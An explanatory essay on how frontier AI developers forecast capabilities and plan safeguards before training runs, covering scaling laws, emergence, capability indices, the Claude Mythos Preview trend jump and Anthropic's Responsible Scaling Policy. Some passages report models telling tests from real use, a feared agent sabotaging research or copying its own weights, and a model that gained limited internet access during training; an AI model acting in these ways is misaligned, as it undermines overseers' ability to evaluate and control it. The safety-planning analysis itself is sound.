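# How frontier AI developers plan safety work when a training run's capabilities cannot be known in advance

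## What a developer knows before a training run, and what it does not

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what any existing model can do. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each model comes out of one or more training runs. A training run is a computation that the company plans and pays for as a unit, either to produce a model or to carry out a large further stage of its training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

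Safety work on a frontier model includes testing it for dangerous abilities, protecting it against theft and misuse, and checking how it acts in situations that its developers did not foresee. The company has to assign people, chips and time to this work before it knows what the run will produce. The model's abilities become visible only during and after training. By then there may be little time left, because many protections take far longer to build than a test takes to run.

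### How a frontier model is made

Developers first train small models with different data and designs. They use the results to choose settings for the expensive run and to estimate how it will go, with the help of scaling laws, which are regularities in how performance changes with scale. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) published work at this small scale in *EvoLM*. They trained over 100 models with 1 billion or 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, also called weights, that hold what a model has learned) and followed them through the stages of training. They did this because splitting training into several stages makes it hard for developers who build on a model to judge what the design choices at each stage contributed. That difficulty is also a reason for caution when extrapolating from small models.

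Pretraining is the first and usually the broadest stage. The model learns to predict billions or trillions of examples of text and other data. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, which staff can test before training ends. Staff also watch the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

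In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes after pretraining, the model attempts tasks, such as a mathematics problem or a program that must pass certain checks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) explains that pretraining fits a model to a fixed outside dataset, while in RL the model learns from its own output. Staff can therefore inspect the pretraining dataset before the run, but not the attempts that will shape the model in RL, because the model has not made them yet. Loss does not help here either because, as Kaplan points out, it does not depend on RL, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements during 2025 came increasingly from techniques that developers apply after pretraining. A forecast that covers only pretraining therefore misses much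 of what a safety team wants to know.

Post-training includes RL and further training on worked examples. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, is part of post-training. It is one kind of safeguard, or protection against harm. Others include filters on a model's inputs and outputs, monitoring of its use, and security for its weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report*'s second Key Update (2025), developers spread safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does less damage.

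The company then connects the model to other software, which engineers call scaffolding when it lets the model plan, remember things, browse the web or operate a computer. Staff often get access to the resulting system before anyone else does. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines internal deployment as the deployment of AI systems within the companies that develop them, and treats it as a major source of both benefit and risk. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that companies increasingly use AI systems to build the next version of those systems.

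Developers can release a model to outsiders in several ways. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions gradual release, gated access and access through the developer's own servers, and notes that uncertainty about what happens downstream makes it hard to choose among them. Some companies publish the weights for anyone to download. A developer may also keep a trained model inside the company, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra when it judged that the model fell short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

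### Four unknowns

Before a training run starts, the developer does not know how capable the model will be overall, which specific abilities it will have, how it will behave, or what later tools and prompts will enable it to do. People often call all four "capabilities", but they require different kinds of evidence.

Overall capability is the easiest to forecast, because it averages over many tasks and tends to move with quantities such as loss. But the forecast can be hard to check. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a 2026 update from the nonprofit evaluator METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. If tests cannot measure a finished model's capability accurately, the developer also learns less about how far to trust its next forecast.

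Even with an accurate forecast of overall capability, a developer would not know which specific abilities the model will have. Bengio and colleagues describe performance as "jagged", meaning that a model can do well at some difficult tasks and fail at others that look simpler. Safety planning depends on a few abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and an average over hundreds of tasks is weak evidence about any one of them. For abilities like these, companies' safety policies describe a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the company says it will require stronger protections.

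The UK government warned in its 2023 paper *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* that new capabilities and risks can appear while companies are developing and deploying a model. Three years later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as a reason why it is hard to make safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Developers can remain uncertain about a model's capabilities even after training it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

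A model's abilities do not determine how it will behave. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software might refuse to look for one, look when a user asks, or look unasked while doing another job. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, attributes this difficulty to the fact that people specify how a model learns but leave what it learns to the training. Nobody fully understands how the resulting model will act in unfamiliar situations. Tests help, but Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they once did, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it would be from a model that could not tell the difference.

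What a model can do with the right tools and prompts is the hardest of these to determine. A model that fails a task in a bare chat window may manage it with a web browser, memory and more computing time. A small amount of further training can also change what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who produced highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. Testers therefore work on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to make a test show the most a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation among the features that companies' policies share, and describes its aim as not underestimating the model.

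Bengio and colleagues observe that benchmarks often overstate how useful a model is in practice. Tests can also understate what a model can do if elicitation is poor. Overstatement matters more to a product team, but understatement is usually the more serious error for a safety team, because customers and attackers will keep trying new ways to use the model for as long as they have access.

A developer also learns about the four unknowns at different times. It has a fair idea of overall capability by the end of RL. It learns about a specific ability when somebody runs the right test, which may happen late or never. It keeps learning about the model's behaviour as people use it, and new tools can change what the model is able to do long after its release.

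### Why risk starts before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still on the company's own computers, which makes all this harder to manage. Testing before sale suits cars, toys and medicines better, because their main danger is to the customer.

Theft is the clearest example, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. METR points out that a company can stop harm that comes through its customers or staff by ending their access to the model, but it can't prevent theft just by ending a training run. The weights already exist, and someone may steal them unless the company deletes them or guards them well.

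Staff can also misuse a model, for ideological or practical reasons, and they may be working with a version that lacks the public product's protections. METR calls a model "helpful-only" if its developer has trained it to carry out requests but has not yet added refusals or filters. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) distinguishes internal use from public use by how the company configures the system, the privileged access the system gets, and the high stakes of the work. It adds that when a public product misbehaves, users notice and companies often respond, whereas problems in internal use produce no such public signal.

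Models can also act through tools during RL and internal use, so a mistake or an unwanted aim can have effects beyond the text they produce. METR argued in January 2025 that an agent pursuing unintended goals could sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company's systems, and that such risks could arise even during training. Part of this concern had become practical by September 2026. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The episode shows that a model can get past a restriction before release, though it is not evidence that the model had long-term aims of its own.

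METR considers testing before release necessary and able to prevent many harms by outside users, but says it comes too late for the other risks. It asks companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to secure the weights before developing still more powerful models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, likewise treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own protections.

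### Discovery time and lead time

A hypothetical training run shows how these pieces fit together. Month 0 is the start of pretraining, and the numbers were chosen only to make the arithmetic easy.

- Month −3: the company reserves chips, assigns staff and begins small trial runs.
- Month 0: pretraining starts. The company expects a model moderately better than its last one.
- Month 2: a checkpoint matches the forecast, and tests for dangerous abilities find nothing new.
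- Month 3: pretraining ends and RL begins.
- Month 4: a checkpoint finds and exploits software flaws that defeated the previous model. No forecast had covered this.
- Month 5: staff start to use the model in their work.
- Month 7: the company plans to release it.
- Month 9: a customer connects it to new tools, and it completes a task that it had failed in every test.

The company discovers the software ability in month 4, with a test that might take a week. The safeguards are slower. Lead time is the time from deciding to build a safeguard, team or test to having it working. If the company waits for the discovery before it starts to build, then

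gap = discovery time + lead time − time at which exposure begins.

A positive gap is a period in which the danger exists without the safeguard. A filter against misuse by the public has a lead time of five months, so its gap is 4 + 5 − 7, or two months. The result is very different for other safeguards.

| Safeguard | Exposure begins | Lead time | Ready if begun in month 4 | Gap | Latest start with no gap |
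|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of staff use | Month 5 | 2 months | Month 6 | 1 month | Month 3 |
| Misuse filter for the public | Month 7 | 5 months | Month 9 | 2 months | Month 2 |
| Stronger security for the weights | Month 4 | 9 months | Month 13 | 9 months | Month −5 |

To have the filter ready for release, the company would have had to start on it in month 2, when its tests had just found nothing new. It would have had to start work on protecting the weights at least two months before it reserved the chips. In both cases, if the company had waited for evidence, the evidence would have come after it needed to start.

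The company can try to look for a dangerous ability sooner, though an earlier checkpoint is a less finished model, and one from before RL may not have the ability at all. It can build safeguards before it finds the ability, and accept that some of them will guard against abilities that never appear. Or it can postpone the exposure, which would leave chips idle or delay a product. Companies have allowed for postponement on paper. According to METR, their policies commonly include a commitment to halt development if worrying capabilities emerge before the right protections can be put in place.

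How much a halt achieves depends on when it happens. In the invented run, moving the release from month 7 to month 9 closes the filter's gap but does not protect the weights, which have been worth stealing since month 4. To avoid that risk of theft, the company would have had to strengthen its security beforehand or stop the run before the ability appeared, when it had no sign that the ability was coming.

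## Forecasting capabilities before the run

A developer can forecast a new model's performance from small trial runs of the same design or from the record of previously released models. Trial runs give good forecasts of loss but inconsistent forecasts of abilities. The release record gives a rough forecast of overall capability. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced a model about five months ahead of the company's own trend line.

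### Scaling laws

Developers measure the size of a training run by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. For a language model this is roughly six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. With a fixed recipe of data, network design and settings, loss falls as compute grows, along a curve of the form

L(C) = aC^b + c.

Here C is the compute and L(C) is the loss at the end of the run. The exponent b is negative, so the term aC^b shrinks as C grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain with any amount of compute, because text is partly unpredictable. To use the formula, staff train several small models with the planned recipe, record the compute and final loss of each, and find the values of a, b and c that fit best. Then they put in the compute of the planned run to predict its final loss.

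With invented numbers, three trial runs might give the top three rows of this table.

| Share of the planned compute | Final loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 1.35 | |
| 1/1,000 | 1.20 | 0.15 |
| 1/100 | 1.08 | 0.12 |
| 1/10 (extrapolated) | 0.984 | 0.096 |
| Full run (extrapolated) | 0.907 | 0.077 |

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss four-fifths as much as the previous one did. That makes b about −0.097 and the floor 0.6, which is the value the loss would approach if compute kept increasing. Real trial runs are noisy, and errors in the fit grow the further it is extrapolated. If the true ratio were 0.85 instead of 0.8, the full run would finish at a loss of 0.891.

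OpenAI published the best-known test of this method in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It fitted the formula to models trained the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on code from the company's internal codebase, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and it was accurate.

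OpenAI also predicted part of a coding test, HumanEval, in which a model writes short Python programs that must pass automatic checks. This time the small models had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the formula was

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k),

where E is the average over a set of problems, and α and k are positive constants. The logarithm is useful because it separates a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts from one that solves it once in 100, though both would probably fail on a single attempt. But it needs at least one success. OpenAI therefore restricted the method to problems that every small model solved at least once when given many attempts.

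The GPT-4 Technical Report excluded the 15 hardest HumanEval coding problems from its forecast and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as accurate for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The result is impressive, but the exclusion matters for safety planning because the abilities that most worry a safety team are often ones that no small model has shown.

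The report also described a trend that reversed. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, even when the outcome went the other way. Larger models had done worse at this than smaller ones, but GPT-4 got almost everything right. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend to GPT-4 would have predicted a further decline.

### Why loss does not reveal abilities

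Loss is an average over every token in a test text, and a dangerous ability may affect very few of them. Suppose a text of a million tokens contains 100 that a model could predict only if it knew how to exploit a certain kind of software flaw. If the model's probability for those tokens rises from 1% to 90%, its loss on each falls by ln 90, or about 4.5, but the average over the whole text falls by only 0.00045. The loss forecasts now in use are far too imprecise to detect that change.

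Researchers have disputed for longer whether abilities themselves arrive suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On simple arithmetic, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their scores rose sharply. On this view, a developer could train a series of small models right up to the size where an ability appears and find no sign of it.

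Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. For example, a test might count a ten-token answer as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

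| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model's ability can improve steadily while its score on an all-or-nothing test seems to jump. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer came to the right one, the improvement looked smooth.

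I think of these as claims about different things, and a planner needs both.

An attacker gains nothing from a program with nine correct steps out of ten, so the abilities that matter for safety often do appear suddenly, whatever causes the jump. Giving partial credit can still provide advance notice, because those scores rise steadily while the number of finished attacks stays near zero and then climbs sharply.

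Partial credit works less well for multiple-choice tests, which developers often use to measure knowledge of biology and chemistry. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the problem to the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 30% will choose it if the three wrong options have 25%, 25% and 20%, but not if one of them has 40%. To forecast the score, a developer would have to predict how the model will divide probability among the wrong options as well as how much it will give the correct one.

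### Watching for precursors

Some abilities depend on an internal mechanism that forms earlier in training, and staff can look for that mechanism. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tried this with induction, the ability to continue a pattern that has appeared before. If a text has mentioned "Harlan Quist" and "Harlan" comes up again, a model with this ability predicts "Quist". Induction depends on a component called a previous-token head, which lets the model look back from each token to the one before it.

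Howe trained 30 very small, two-layer language models on an artificial language, varying only their random starting values. The order in which the models formed a previous-token head almost perfectly predicted the order in which they acquired induction (rank correlation 0.977). The median warning was 975 training steps, or about 15% of the time to induction. An alarm based on loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it mostly detected the change as it happened.

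An alarm also has to stay silent when a model will not develop the ability. Howe tested this with models that could not learn induction, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer, and the alarm stayed silent for all of them. But in a second kind of artificial language, the previous-token head was useful for another purpose, and the alarm went off for all 10 models that could not learn induction. The false alarms disappeared when Howe also required an early sign in the model's behaviour.

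Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the event, so after an alarm at step 5,000, the event would come at about step 5,950. Before a final test on five new models, Howe fixed a range for the prediction, which for the same alarm would be steps 5,550 to 6,800. The event fell within the predicted range for all five models.

Howe's experiments differ greatly from a frontier training run. Howe studied one ability, induction, in two-layer models and in public models of up to 1 billion parameters, and describes frontier use as "not established". Researchers know the precursor of induction, but not those of most dangerous abilities. A frontier developer also has only one expensive run to observe, with no comparison models that cannot learn the ability. In separate experiments on small networks, Howe found that alarms tuned to avoid false positives could stop working when the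 training method changed, and frontier developers change their methods often.

### Trend lines and a combined index

Instead of predicting one test, a developer can combine many into an index. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and relates them by

expected score = σ(k(A − D)).

A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, k is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A, D and k are estimated together. Scores from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one put the two on the same scale, so the scale can continue after the best models have mastered the old one.

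A forecaster can plot the index against release date and extend the trend line. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares predicting a benchmark result directly from date or compute with a two-step method, which predicts a combined score and then converts it into a benchmark result using an S-shaped curve. The conversion makes an index useful for safety planning because a company wants to know about specific capabilities, such as hacking or biology, rather than an overall score. The conversion works only when there are enough scores from earlier models to fit the curve.

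The rate of progress can also change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index has risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than it did before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which use RL to learn to work through problems at length. A forecast that extended the trend from early 2024 would have underestimated later scores.

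### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reported gains above the previous trend. The company gave the size of the deviation in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that followed nine days later. It had fitted a line through eight of its models up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the line, and

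5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years, or about five months.

The figures are consistent with Anthropic's chart, where Opus 4.6 is at about 153 and Mythos Preview is at about 161. The line rises 2.3 points in the 61 days between the two releases, which leaves 5.7 of the 8 points unexplained.

Eight models are a small sample for fitting a line, though. If they were evenly spaced in time, a 95% prediction interval for the next model would extend about 3.1 times the typical scatter on either side of the line. Mythos Preview's deviation of 5.8 points would fall outside that interval only if the scatter was below about 1.9 points. Individual scores are also uncertain. On Epoch AI's public index, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Mythos Preview's deviation is larger, but not vastly larger, than the distance from Gemini 3 Pro's score to either end of its interval.

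The deviation also depends on which date is used for the model. An early version of Mythos Preview was in internal use from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Using that date for the same score would add about 1.6 points to the deviation, but the early version may have been weaker, and the other models would need the same adjustment.

It is harder to say whether the jump was also an acceleration. Anthropic estimated that its trend had become 1.86 times steeper if the bend was placed at Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times steeper if it was placed at Opus 4.6. The larger estimate depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was then only 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the error bars, but this is weak evidence against an acceleration because Opus 4.7 was not Anthropic's most capable model.

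A jump in capabilities could come from a single larger model, after which progress would return to its earlier pace. It would be more worrying if AI were accelerating progress by speeding up Anthropic's research, because the resulting models could speed up research further. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's gains to factors other than AI speeding up its research, but was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model.

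Evidence from later models has not settled the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR thought much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous commentator dprkay replotted the published scores and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits them well.

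Another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, offered a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale RL later than OpenAI did. If so, its steeper line shows a one-time increase in pace, not the start of a continuing acceleration. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's sped up similarly only in late 2025.

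These readings lead to very different plans. In a year, the old slope adds 13.6 points to Mythos Preview's score, and a slope 1.63 times as steep adds about 22. The steeper trend that dprkay takes from METR's chart adds 29, about 15 points more than the old slope, and that difference is more than a year of progress at the old pace.

### Compute and loss as measures of progress

Outsiders often use training compute as a stand-in for capability because they can estimate it from a company's chips and the length of a run. But the scaling law holds only for a fixed training recipe. A recipe that needs a third of the compute to reach the same loss lets a company train an equally good model with a smaller run, or a much better one with a run of the same size. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that such algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Most Claude models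 released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of their compute were typically too high. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Loss reflects better recipes. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed it as a measure that developers could share, and published OpenAI's own record of log-perplexity, another name for loss. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that loss is calculated by taking the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaging the results and changing the sign.

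According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These figures mean that the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. The differences look small compared with the differences in what the models could do. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, but the figure gives no way to tell which ones they will be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which log-perplexity.

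Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Steady growth in compute would have slowed the decline, because each tenfold increase lowers loss by less than the one before, as in the invented table above, so something else must have changed.

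One explanation for the steep line is that several delayed improvements arrived together. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power within a few months. If so, the line shows OpenAI catching up, and extending it would give forecasts that are too high. Measurement problems may also make the line steeper. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens, and notes that the company had only a small amount of held-out data.

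An accurate loss figure still does not account for reinforcement learning. Kaplan's post compared loss with scores on Anthropic's index, and *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) includes these figures for OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. On Anthropic's old trend of 13.6 points a year, that gain would take more than a year and a half. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of it to RL. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points below o3, so a safety team that planned around loss would have prepared for GPT-4.5 to be the more capable of the two.

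The opposite mismatch can also occur. OpenAI's loss record bends sharply in 2026, while two capability indices do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that this gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens as they work on a problem.

Loss is also hard to compare between companies, since each measures it on its own code, and a company could distort it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to tokens that occur in that text. A developer that uses loss for its own planning has no reason to distort it, but can still change it unintentionally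 by changing its data or tokens.

### Using the forecasts in a plan

The loss forecast is most useful as a check on a run in progress. If a checkpoint's loss differs from the forecast, staff know that some assumption behind the plan was wrong, and they can repeat their tests for dangerous abilities sooner than scheduled. They learn little about those abilities from a loss that matches the forecast, and nothing about what RL will add.

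Forecasts of performance on a particular task are worth making when small models occasionally succeed at it and staff can run enough attempts to measure a low success rate. A company might predict, for example, how many known software flaws of a familiar kind its next model will find. If no small model has succeeded, the company has no success rate to extrapolate, and the failures in trial runs are a poor reason to leave a test out of the plan.

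Planners can use an index to estimate when models will reach a general level of ability, and past misses to decide how much margin to leave. After Mythos Preview, a cautious planner might assume that each new model could be five months ahead of the trend, and have ready the safeguards that would otherwise not be needed until five months later. Planners cannot tell from the index which safeguards those are. Mythos Preview's extra points did not show that its most consequential new ability would be finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic learned this by testing the model.

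Developers cannot yet base a plan for a frontier run on precursors, and even a reliable warning might come too late to build safeguards. Fifteen per cent of a three-month pretraining run is about two weeks, while the quickest safeguard in the previous section's hypothetical run took two months to build.

Compute is the only quantity a developer knows almost exactly in advance. If a run will use much more compute than the last one, the developer has good reason to prepare for a larger jump in capabilities. But a better training recipe or more effective RL can also improve capabilities without more compute, so equal compute is not a good reason to prepare for a similar model.

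## Commitments made before the results are known

A company that cannot predict what a training run will produce can still decide in advance what it would do about a dangerous result. Most frontier developers have published such decisions in documents often called frontier safety frameworks. The core of a framework is the if-then commitment, in which the company names a dangerous ability and the safeguards it would require, and promises not to take some further step until those safeguards are working.

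### Why companies make the promise early

The first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a typical condition in an if-then commitment. It covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them. The safeguards for such systems include classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, controls on which trusted users are exempt from this blocking, and better security for the model's weights.

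Commitments also differ in which steps they block. Some apply only to public release, while others extend to further training or to use by the company's own staff. A commitment that covers only release does not prevent the weights from being stolen beforehand.

The argument for committing before a training run is that a delay is harder to accept afterward, when the company has spent the money and a rival may be weeks from releasing a similar model. Before the run, the delay is only a possibility, and the company can still act to avoid it.

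Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safeguard costs $40 million to build in advance and the next model has a 10% chance of needing it. If the model needs the safeguard and the company has not built it, holding the model back will cost $600 million. A company that intends to keep its promise to hold the model back in that case has an expected loss of $60 million if it doesn't build early, so it is better off spending the $40 million. A company that would release the model regardless doesn't face that loss and can skip the safeguard. A credible promise can therefore lead a company to build a safeguard even if it never has to pause.

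The calculation no longer applies when the company cannot build the safeguard in time, however much it spends. It must then pause, break the promise, or decide that the model has not crossed the threshold. The last option is the easiest, and the company usually makes that judgment itself.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, traces the policy's history. The first version defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched safeguards to levels of capability. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It could loosen these restrictions in response to a rival only in an "extreme emergency",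 such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe.

The first version also committed Anthropic to using 1% of compute for elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer between the models it had tested and a dangerous threshold. After a year, it checked its own compliance. Anthropic (2026) reported on its policy page that its latest tests had finished three days late, that some had lacked basic elicitation techniques, and that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The lapse over the buffer is the most instructive, because Anthropic conceded that its methods could not confidently predict the buffer it had promised.

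Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but made the details more flexible. Anthropic now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of running tests fixed in advance. The policy now described safeguards by what they had to achieve rather than listing specific measures. It also widened the exception concerning rivals. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic could now lower its own safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

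The promise seems to have led Anthropic to develop safeguards early. In October 2024 Anthropic described four planned layers of ASL-3 protection against misuse, including real-time classifiers and a procedure for responding to newly discovered ways around them. It activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic was therefore working on the protections at least seven months before it had a model it thought might need them.

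But eight days before that release, Anthropic narrowed what ASL-3 security had to achieve. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the security had to stop, while the previous version had excluded only those working for a state. Anthropic explained that it was concerned about many people getting access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through users defeating the safeguards than through an employee stealing the weights. That may well be right, but a change in the requirements is easier to trust when the company makes it long before they apply.

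### Version 3

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. Several revisions followed, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it expects to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. It will not commit to following its recommendations for the industry if other developers do not.

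| Subject | Before version 3 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing when safeguards are not ready | Company commitment, with an exception for rivals | Commitment to delay in two scenarios that depend on rivals |
| ASL-3 protections against help with known chemical and biological weapons | Company commitment | Company commitment |
| Security against theft by states | Company commitment for more capable models | Industry recommendation |
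| A full argument that risks from misaligned AI are acceptable, once AI can do an entry-level researcher's job | Company commitment | Industry recommendation to make a "strong argument", with a different threshold |
| Future improvements in safety work | No public list of goals | Public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which are not hard commitments |
| Published assessment of overall risk | Reports on capabilities and on safeguards | Commitment to publish Risk Reports |

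Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic weakened its commitment to stronger safeguards in the future but did not lower any already in place. They also find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even the commitments it still makes unconditionally.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of dangerous abilities, along with cyber operations, which the old policy had listed as under assessment without a formal threshold. Six weeks later Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which had a new ability to find and exploit software flaws. Version 3.4 still has no threshold for that ability. Anthropic took precautions outside the policy, but any if-then commitment covers only the abilities its writers thought to include.

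Anthropic has had trouble defining the threshold for automated AI research, rewriting it in April and again in July. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress also crosses it. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the increase, and further acceleration must look likely. If effective scale normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means it grows 81-fold (9 × 9).

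Even this careful definition leaves room for dispute. Anthropic made two estimates of how much its capability trend had steepened by the time of Mythos Preview, one below a doubling and one above it, and the company would still have to determine how much of the change was due to AI.

### What Anthropic must report, and when

A Risk Report assesses the danger from all of Anthropic's relevant models together. Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months, covering its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Each report includes every publicly deployed model, along with internal models that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Those internal models include, at a minimum, any that Anthropic is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

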